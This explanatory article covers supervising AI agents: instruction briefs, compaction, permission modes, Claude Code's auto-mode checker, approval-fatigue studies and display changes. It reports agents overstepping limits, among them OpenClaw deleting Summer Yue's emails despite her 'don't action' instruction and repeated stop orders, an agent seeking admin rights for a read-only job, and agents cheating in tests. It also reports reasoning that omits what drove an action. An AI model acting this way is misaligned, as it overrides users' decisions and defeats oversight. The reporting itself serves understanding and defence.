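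Cherny's example was a request to rewrite Claude's desktop app in another programming language, compare screenshots of the two versions pixel by pixel, and not stop until it was done. The prompt is short, but the existing app shows what every screen should look like. The sales manager has no finished summary to compare against, though a good report from an earlier quarter would help. Shihipar likewise recommends pointing the agent to existing code instead of describing it.

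The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, because Cherny objects to dictating the method, whereas the experiments removed the goal, the object or the restrictions. Dictating the method can lead to worse results, since Shihipar finds that Claude will follow very specific instructions even when a change of course would be better. The manager could instead write: "Draft a one-page summary for the regional sales team of our ten largest customers by invoiced revenue, net of refunds, in fiscal Q3. Use the October export in the finance folder. Leave out contract terms. Save it as a draft email and don't send it." This brief answers all eight questions in 45 words and adds two limits, but leaves the agent free to decide how to produce the figures. Because many models are sensitive to rewording, a brief that has worked is worth keeping word for word.

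Usage data is consistent with this view but can't prove it. In Anthropic's data on 400,000 sessions, 15% of sessions with users rated as novices reached verified success, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. The rating was based on how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom, so the effect of precision alone is unknown.

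### A prompt, a standing file or a plan

For a small job, a prompt written on the spot is usually enough. Anthropic suggests skipping the plan if the user could describe the change in one sentence. A one-off prompt fails when the user forgets to repeat something the agent was told last week, or when the job runs so long that the harness summarises the conversation.

Standing instruction files save users from repeating rules that always hold, such as how to run the tests. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. These files tend to grow, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ignore rules in a long one. Adding a rule after every mistake may therefore make Claude less likely to follow the earlier ones. Anthropic advises deleting any line whose removal wouldn't cause mistakes. Even a short file doesn't guarantee compliance, because Claude treats it as "context, not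 enforced configuration", according to Anthropic. To block an action regardless of the model's output, the user needs a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call.

With a plan, the agent first reads the relevant material and proposes what to do, and the user corrects the proposal before the agent changes anything. In *How I Use Claude Code* (2026), the developer Boris Tane says he never lets Claude write code until he has approved a written plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. These developers set rules in advance and planned with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing its work.

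A plan lets the user correct the agent's guesses early, when they are easy to fix. But it shows only the choices that the agent has put into words. A plan with the step "rank the customers" can hide the same wrong guess as the finished summary, and a plan doesn't help a user who approves it without reading it. Some problems also appear only once the work is under way. Shihipar has Claude interview him beforehand, one question at a time, starting with the questions whose answers would change the design. He also has Claude keep a file of notes during the work. If it has to depart from the plan, it is supposed to take the conservative option and log this under "Deviations". He can then check the guesses in the log, but it includes only those that Claude recorded.

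### How compaction loses an instruction

In a long run, even a clear instruction can disappear during compaction. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues identified 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

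Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries drop prohibitions because a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without them. The agent can also often recover what it was building from its own files, while a prohibition typed into the chat may exist nowhere else. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents three rules against cheating and asked for constraints to be kept in the summary. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth, because each summary builds on the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex. An agent may still follow a rule that is missing from its summary, and the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain when the cheating began.

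Where the user puts an instruction affects whether it survives compaction, when the agent summarises the conversation. Anthropic explains that Claude Code reloads the CLAUDE.md file in a project's main folder after compaction, but summarises rules that apply only to certain files or subfolders along with the conversation. A restriction that has to last for the whole job therefore belongs in that main file, not in the chat.

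### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost hundreds of emails this way, by her own account. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat. She had tried it for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, where it suggested which emails to archive or delete and waited for her approval. She then asked it for suggestions on her real inbox too, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced.

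The agent began deleting instead. One of its commands carried the note "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a keep list. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it kept running commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes. The following week, the researcher Kate Crawford said at the Mobile World Congress that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox (Fortune, 2026). That was probably an exaggeration, given the keep list and the cut-off date.

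Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is plausible, since Salle and colleagues cite an earlier test, mostly of open-weight models, in which instructions like "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction only about 17% of the time. But her posts don't include the summary that compaction produced, and another cause may have contributed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's instruction files, but said she might have missed something.

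She called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Those weeks tested whether the agent's suggestions were sensible and whether it waited for approval in a short conversation. If the toy inbox never triggered compaction, they couldn't show whether the instruction would survive it. A trial on a copy of the full inbox would have been a better test. In Claude Code, a user can also run the /compact command during a trial to check whether the agent still follows the instruction.

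Afterwards, the agent apologised and told Yue it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory, to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. That rule may last longer than a chat message, but it is still text that the model may not follow. With an enforced limit, such as read-only access to the mailbox, the deletion commands would have failed even with the instruction gone. Blocking one particular delete command would have been weaker, since the agent might have found another way to delete the emails. Read-only access would still have let the agent make its suggestions, which was all Yue had asked for, but she would have had to delete the emails herself or grant wider access after checking the list.

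## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

The harness enforces permission settings, so unlike instructions, they don't depend on the model following them. Before each tool call, the harness checks the user's settings and then runs the call, refuses it or shows a permission prompt, where the user can approve or reject that call.

Approval prompts protect users only if they read them. Claude Code originally asked before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. The alternatives either try to keep some of the protection with fewer prompts or give it up.

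### The five main choices

| Choice | What runs without a prompt | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Reading files and little else | The user can stop any edit or command before it takes effect | Constant interruptions, and users stop reading |
| Allow listed actions | Whatever matches the user's rules | The same action always gets the same answer | Broad rules let almost anything through, and narrow ones leave many prompts |
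| Use an automatic checker | Whatever a second model judges acceptable | Long runs without interruptions | The checker makes mistakes, and the user may never see them |
| Work in a sandbox | Anything that stays inside an isolated environment | Limits the damage whatever the cause | Takes setting up, and doesn't suit jobs that need real accounts |
| Remove all prompts | Nearly everything | No interruptions and no setup | Almost nothing stops a mistake |

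Claude Code offers all five. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends approving actions by hand for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and removing prompts only inside containers or virtual machines isolated from the user's system. Another mode runs pre-approved actions and refuses any that would otherwise cause a prompt, which suits scheduled jobs because nobody is there to answer. Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, so a user can ban one command and still work without interruptions.

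An allow list protects users better when its rules are narrow. Letting an agent run a project's tests without asking is a small concession, but letting it run any Python command is a very large one, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start any other program.

A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone judging actions correctly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and a sandbox reduces the damage. Anthropic says that Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without prompts, and that a command that can't run in the sandbox, for example because it needs a website the user hasn't allowed, goes through the normal permission process. Willison quotes the company's argument that if passwords and access keys never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it. He also complains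 that makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for users to know how far to trust them.

Sandboxes suit programming better than office work. An agent can edit and test a copy of a codebase in isolation, but it can't tidy a real inbox without access to it. The nearest equivalent to a sandbox for office work is narrower access, such as the read-only mailbox access that would have been enough for Summer Yue.

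Not every product gives the user this much choice. Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex and two modes of ChatGPT in May and June 2026 (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026). Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. In the Claude chatbot, the agent sometimes created an email draft without asking, even under the "Needs approval" setting. These products change quickly, so some of this may already be out of date.

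### What an automatic checker decides

Many Claude Code users now have an automatic checker they didn't choose, which Anthropic calls auto mode. It became the default for new sessions on three subscription plans on 14 August 2026, and terminal sessions on all plans now start in it. Codex has a similar feature, which was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it.

In Claude Code, the harness first lets through actions with little potential for harm without consulting the checker, a separate model. These include reading and searching files, editing inside the project folder, and actions that match the user's narrow allow rules. Broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, are ignored while the checker is on. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and starting subagents go to the checker. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not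 the agent's explanations, so it judges the agent's actions without being influenced by its justifications.

The checker then decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules for the first decision. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, using code or credentials that the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping review on shared systems.

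The checker is supposed to be strict about authorisation. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the checker should block the cancellation, because the job may belong to someone else. A request to clean up old branches of code doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch from the shared server. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the checker blocked it.

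When the checker blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. If there is no user to prompt, as in a scripted run, it ends the run. This is better than letting the agent finish by a method the user would have refused, but it means that an overnight job may be unfinished in the morning.

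The checker works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about the actions the first one flags. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked 0.4%.

The second pass also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. When an instruction is vague, the agent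 guesses what the user meant, and the checker may accept the same guess.

These results are from March 2026, and Anthropic has changed the checker since. Anthropic wrote at the time that the checker was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The checker may or may not be better than the review people actually do.

### How people answer prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the March article. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

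Users could approve 97% of permission requests without being careless, since a perfectly careful user would approve 97 out of 100 if 97 were harmless. Approval rates for plans and permission requests also aren't directly comparable, because rejecting a plan often means asking for changes. Still, the comparison shows that users are willing to refuse an agent when they have something they can judge. They can judge a plan because it describes the work in ordinary language and they know what they wanted. A permission prompt is harder to judge because it may show a long shell command in the middle of a task the user has half forgotten.

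Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands, and rules broad enough to allow nearly anything were common. About 62% had either removed all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The harness treats that one click as a lasting decision, even if the user was in a hurry.

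In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type this way. The figure was 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Careful code review is therefore a poor guide to how carefully a developer approves actions, which may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

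Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Learning about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, but the gap gives little reason to expect warnings to fix the problem. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of code before and after a change) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

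The answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable. The researchers discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions, mainly because people finished the survey implausibly fast. The sample is not representative of developers in general.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the real share is higher. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

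In this study, 76.6% of practitioners looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request surprised them. Most would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%), access to email and other personal information (58.9%), or full administrator rights (56.1%). Office agents need the kind of access that most of these practitioners refuse, since an agent can't sort someone's email without reading it.

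Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference, because people also click "allow" when they are tired or under deadline pressure. They also found that "deny" is ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another method. He couldn't tell whether that method avoided what he had meant to forbid. Users often do want the agent to find an alternative. But a user who objects to the goal, not just to one command, has to say so, because clicking "deny" doesn't show which one they object to.

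### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for making the checker the default is an experiment run through a research vendor. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job in a test environment. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the checker's decisions on the same commands.

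The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the checker stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the checker stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that the checker had allowed. The remaining figures were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
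| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Under these conditions, having a person click through prompts adds almost no protection beyond the checker. Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the checker alone. People did especially badly on the 116 commands that the checker missed. They would have caught about 16 of those if their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's.

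Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. This is the best direct evidence here for approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure. Testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on, so shorter sessions alone wouldn't make prompts work well.

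There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic published them to justify a change to its own product, and it also credits that change with about 25% more completed code changes among business customers who adopt it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so some may have approved commands that they would have refused on their own computers. They also knew they were in an evaluation, though not what it was evaluating, which could have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

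The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often either side would have stopped harmless ones. The 13.6% is an average, which could come from a few people who read every prompt and many who read none. In that case, the comparison with the checker would be quite different for a careful reader.

Still, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the checker, and working on their own projects is unlikely to have made that much difference. The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that a checker catches more obviously dangerous commands than people who approve prompts out of habit, but it doesn't show that a checker does better than someone who carefully reads a handful of prompts.

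Anthropic's second comparison, on real sessions, is weaker. From May to June 2026, the company had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, on how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker.

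These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. If each group had 10 harmful sessions but the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 checker sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the checker had prevented nothing. People also chose their own setting, and anyone who followed Anthropic's advice would have picked manual approval for the most sensitive work, where mistakes do more damage. A model did the grading, which adds further uncertainty. The result is consistent with the checker being safer, but it is weak evidence.

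### What other experiments found

In independent experiments, people did better than 13.6%, though not well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

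One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant, and this group blocked 53.9% of unrequested actions. A third group set rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data, and blocked only about 40%.

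The standing rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions when prompted. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without blocking any required ones, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups. The experiment doesn't show why people with standing rules approved more, but writing a rule may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

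The second group's result is the most useful for judging checkers, because the model flagged all seven unrequested actions and people still approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 required actions. A checker that refers doubtful cases to the user therefore depends on the user's judgment. Claude Code's checker mostly blocks the action and tells the agent instead of asking the user, which avoids this weakness but gives the user less say.

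Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the group that decided everything by hand, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many people would welcome. Participants also had nothing real at stake and spent about 11 minutes on the whole study.

Better approval prompts seem to help more than standing rules. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is harmless, but the file contains raw invoice rows. Nothing in the prompt shows this, so even someone who reads every word could approve it.

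| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

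Showing more information produced most of the improvement. The last step, which reorganised the same facts around their consequence, may have helped further, but with 20 people per version the researchers couldn't rule out that it made no difference. The fullest version also takes about twice as long as the shortest, so fifty prompts would take a user about 28 minutes instead of 14. That makes sense for a few important actions but not for every command.

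People's success at stopping bad requests varied widely across the three experiments.

| Experiment | Bad requests each person saw | Share stopped with ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One, among routine requests | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The tasks and participants differed too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern is consistent with people looking harder when they keep finding problems. Real work is much more like the top row. A user who has approved 200 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

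### Whether more prompts can make things worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to argue that asking the user about more actions may not be safer. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of requests. With each further request, the chance of a correct decision falls by two percentage points, until the reviewer catches only 20% of dangerous requests. If the limit is 25 requests, the reviewer is right 60% of the time on the 45th request and 20% of the time from the 65th onward.

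Turan ran this reviewer on 125 agent actions, about two thirds of them dangerous, with a model scoring the risk of each. Dangerous actions get through if the system asks about too few actions, because nobody sees them, or too many, because the tired reviewer approves them. With C at 25, the best policy asked about 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about everything let 57% through. With C at 50, the best policy let 22% through, while asking about everything let 39% through.

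The result follows from Turan's assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and he acknowledges that he didn't measure fatigue in people. Anthropic's testers did get worse with more prompts, which supports the idea. But they rejected only 17% of dangerous commands at the start, not 100%, and this changes the practical conclusion. Suppose a checker flags 89% of dangerous commands and a fresh user rejects 17% of those. Together they stop about 15%, slightly less than the user would alone. If the checker blocks the commands itself, it stops 89%. Users might look harder at a command they know a checker has flagged, but in Yan's experiment people approved nearly half of the actions that the model had passed to them, though the prompts didn't recommend a decision. Cutting the number of prompts therefore helps mainly if the remaining ones are also easier to judge.

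Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, each labeling the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people may disagree more or less than this, but no checker can be right for everyone, and a default setting reflects its maker's tolerance for risk.

### Matching the setting to the job

Developers seem to choose permissions by temperament. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Setting permissions according to the job makes more sense, because the same agent can do far more harm in some settings than in others.

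For programming in a project whose earlier versions are saved, a checker with a sandbox is probably the best choice for most people. The user can undo a bad edit, the sandbox limits what a bad command can reach, and nobody has to read hundreds of permission prompts. Approving each edit by hand adds little, since the user can review all the changes together at the end. Removing the prompts without a sandbox saves little more effort than using a checker, and agents with broad access have already destroyed live data.

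For office work, flat prohibitions are more useful than permission prompts. The sales manager who wants a customer summary can let the agent read the finance folder and write a draft, but forbid it to send anything. Yan's participants avoided "never" rules like this one. The manager has to click once to send the email, and the rule still holds when the manager is tired.

An overnight job shouldn't depend on permission prompts, because nobody will be awake to answer them. The most predictable arrangement is to allow a short list of actions and refuse everything else, but the user has to know in advance which actions the agent will need. A daytime trial run with prompts on is an easy way to find out.

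It is harder to decide what the agent may do when the stakes are high. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when these affect production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It also found that people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, but its advice can still make sense if the review is very different from routinely clicking through prompts. The user can let the agent prepare the change with the checker on, then open a short separate session with manual approval for the few commands that touch the live system. Before approving each one, the user should know what it will change and whether that can be undone. If the prompt doesn't make this clear, it is safer to refuse and ask. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed deletes files himself even when he agrees that the agent's request is justified.

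Permissions also accumulate. Michael and Roesner found that users could not withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder within a session, and that reopened sessions kept their access. In Claude Code, a rule someone wrote for one afternoon's work can still apply months later, with a newer model. It is worth reviewing the saved rules periodically and deleting those that nobody can explain, starting with any that let the agent run any code in a given programming language.

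## Following the agent while it works

A user who no longer approves each action can still watch the agent work and stop it when it goes wrong. This works only if mistakes appear on the screen early enough to act on, but Anthropic, Cursor and Google have all reduced what their coding agents show by default.

### What a user can see during a run

Every tool call passes through the harness, so the harness could display all of them in full. In practice it shows a selection.

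| On the screen | What the user learns | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| File names and search terms | Where the agent is looking | What it took from the files |
| Commands and their output | What ran, and any error it printed | Why the agent chose that command |
| Edits, as before-and-after lines | What changed in each file | What else depends on those lines |
| Displayed reasoning | The assumptions and next steps the model put into words | Influences it didn't put into words |
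| Counts, such as "Read 3 files" | How much the agent has done | Which files, and whether they were the right ones |
| Status words, such as "Working" | That the run hasn't stopped | Whether it is going well |

The names of the files an agent opens are usually the earliest sign of a mistake. Suppose the sales manager's agent opens the August export instead of the October one. A manager who sees the file name can stop the run within seconds. The mistake would be harder to spot in the finished summary, which would look normal.

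Users who read command output can catch failures that the agent has no way to notice. Until a fix on 29 January 2026, a file search in Claude Code that timed out could return an empty result instead of an error, according to Anthropic's release notes. A model that receives an empty result will probably conclude that the text doesn't exist, and may then write a second version of something the project already has. A user who had written the missing function herself would recognize the mistake if she saw the empty result, but not if she saw only that the agent had run one search.

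### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

Claude Code used to print the name of each file the agent read. Version 2.1.20, released on 27 January 2026, replaced the names with counts such as "Read 3 files". The release notes mentioned only that these lines use "Reading" during the work and "Read" afterwards. In February, users complained on GitHub and the programmers' forum Hacker News. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny (bcherny), replied on Hacker News.

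Most of the objections in that thread were about correcting the agent early. One commenter, a chief technology officer, said that files with "payment" in their names can belong to different parts of a business, and that an agent picked the wrong part at least once a day. He wanted to see the file names for the first three seconds so that he could then safely turn to another session. Another commenter had often interrupted the agent after seeing the file names and added context, which saved thousands of tokens. Otherwise, the wrong files would have stayed in the context window until the next compaction.

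Showing file names also helps with security, because the user can see that the agent has just opened a list of passwords or a folder of personnel records. A count of three files read doesn't show which files they were. One user asked what anyone was supposed to do with the number.

Cherny replied that the old display no longer suited the product. When Claude Code launched, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days, and its output could overwhelm people using a terminal. Anthropic had tried the new display internally for over a month, and he said most users preferred it, though it had "missed the mark" for some. He didn't want to hide everything, but thought better models might eventually justify hiding more.

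Cherny is right that nobody can read hundreds of lines of file names as they scroll past, but the users wanted only the names, and mostly at the start, when a wrong turn is easiest to correct. Three file names take up hardly more room than "Read 3 files", but forty take up much more, so a display could show names for the first few reads and counts after that. It is unclear how many users would want this, because people who post complaints may not represent all users, and Cherny gave no figures for the preference he reported.

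Anthropic changed the display several times. It first altered verbose mode, which had printed much more detail, so that it showed file paths but not the other details. People who remembered the old verbose mode kept rejecting this as too much output, and Cherny conceded that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. Version 2.1.45, released on 17 February, added the current file or search term under the summary line while the agent is working on it. This helps someone who is watching, but a user who looks up a minute later sees the count again. *Claude Code Digest* (2026) reports that by April users could switch the detailed transcript on and off with one key and change the overall view with a separate command. brewpirate's *UI & Display* explains that Claude Code can also start in a default, verbose or focus view.

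Some users built their own tools to follow the agent's work. Tessl, which runs a package manager for agent skills, described an open-source one that reconstructs file reads, edits and subagent activity from the session logs Claude Code keeps on the user's computer. Its developer wanted more detail than the counts but less than verbose mode showed.

### Similar complaints about Cursor and Antigravity

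Cursor's users had the same argument with its makers, on a smaller scale. Around version 2.3, released in December, some users saw a file's name while the agent was reading it but only the word "Read" afterwards, as one reported in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*. Cursor's staff suspected a fault connected with an add-on that made many tool calls. Later, in *Not being able to see what the agent is doing*, abdoomalik wrote that the agent started from a wrong assumption in almost half of his requests, then edited the wrong files and built more code on top. He had relied on the agent's displayed activity to catch this early. A staff member replied that the agent still streamed its reasoning, tool calls and edits, but that the detail "now sits behind a click". The staff member also pointed to a setting that brings the detail back, which solved his problem.

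Google's Antigravity removed live terminal output from the agent's chat and offered no setting to restore it, according to *Hard-removing terminal visibility wasn't simplification. It was abandoning your real users*, a post on Google's developer forum. The poster could no longer see exit codes, the numbers a program returns to signal success or failure, and had to ask the agent whether a process was still running. He resorted to sending output to temporary files or running the commands himself in another window. Another user, who had regularly entered the agent's terminal to grant it administrator rights, could no longer do so.

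Hiding a detail that the user can bring back with one click is somewhat inconvenient. But if the user can only find out whether a command is still running by asking the agent, they have to rely on the model's account of its own work, which watching the agent was supposed to avoid.

*Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column of 27 May, opens with a meeting that Anthropic arranged in Oxfordshire for 50 heads of large European companies, and with Mythos, the model that was keeping Anthropic's chief executive busy. The headline and opening are about Anthropic's newest models, so the column is weak evidence that business customers share the forum users' complaint about file names.

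### Why displayed reasoning can mislead

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a harness can show it. Claude Code now hides it by default. In April 2026, Cherny, again posting as bcherny, wrote that most people don't look at it, that leaving out the summaries makes responses faster, and that the model still reasons as before. A setting brings back the summaries, but not the full reasoning. By default, the transcript on the user's computer doesn't contain the reasoning either, so someone who wonders the next morning why the agent deleted a function can't look it up.

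Users in that thread had found the reasoning useful. One user often noticed while reading it that he had left something out of his instructions. Another had written a program that interrupts his unattended agents whenever their reasoning contains the word "pragmatic", because in his experience a poor shortcut follows. Others had seen the model write confused reasoning and then do the right thing.

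Even complete reasoning may omit what drove an action. In an Anthropic experiment quoted by a commenter, models answered questions that included a hint about the answer. Among the cases where a model had used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old, and newer ones may mention such influences more often. The mismatch can arise because the reasoning is text that the model generates on the way to an answer, and nothing forces it to list every influence.

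For a user following a run, worrying reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than reassuring reasoning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent is taking an improper shortcut, and that its reasoning would mention the shortcut a quarter of the time. An explanation that mentions no shortcut lowers the chance only to about 16%. If the user reads "I'll skip the failing test for now", the shortcut is almost certain, and the user can interrupt.

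Users also have difficulty seeing how hard the model is reasoning. In April, Claude Code's progress indicator gained the phrases "still thinking", "thinking more" and "almost done thinking", which help users tell a slow agent from a stuck one, according to *Claude Code Changelog* (2026). Anthropic explained that Opus 4.6 at high effort had sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen, and that it lowered the default effort after reports of this. Cherny says that a dialog told users about the change and let them opt out. One commenter still noticed the change only when the quality of the output dropped, and spent perhaps a day repairing the results.

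### How developers supervise in practice

The interviews that Dhanorkar and colleagues published in June 2026 suggest that many developers wouldn't have used a fuller display much. Most of the 17 never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who opened the logs only glanced at them. Instead they watched for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent "starts doing random things".

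The researchers suspect this is because the jobs were small. Participants split their work into pieces that the agent finished quickly, so they could easily wait and look at the result. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents worked for much shorter stretches than they do now. The sample also leaned towards people in well-resourced firms who hardly worried about the cost of tokens. Someone who has to pay for a failed four-hour run has more reason to watch the first few minutes.

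One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track when he corrected it midway, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. This is another reason to catch mistakes early, because restarting after two minutes wastes almost nothing.

Most of the supervision therefore happened afterwards, and there the developers used four shortcuts:

1. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
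2. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
3. They skimmed summaries, file lists and explanations for anything odd.
4. They trusted the agent on matters they didn't know themselves, such as an unfamiliar library.

The researchers describe these as necessary adaptations to a volume of work that nobody could check in full, rather than as signs of laziness. The first one is the riskiest when nobody watches the run, because a plan records only what the agent intended. In February 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault in Claude Code that could make the agent lose its planning mode after compaction and start making changes while the user still expected a plan. One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. This catches errors that only one agent makes, but both may well misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

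People who build these tools have also moved away from watching them work. According to Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu recalled in July 2026 that using the agent once meant monitoring every step and reading every prompt. The Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand, but Willison reports that it increasingly leaves the product's outer layers to automated review.

### Approving more and interrupting more

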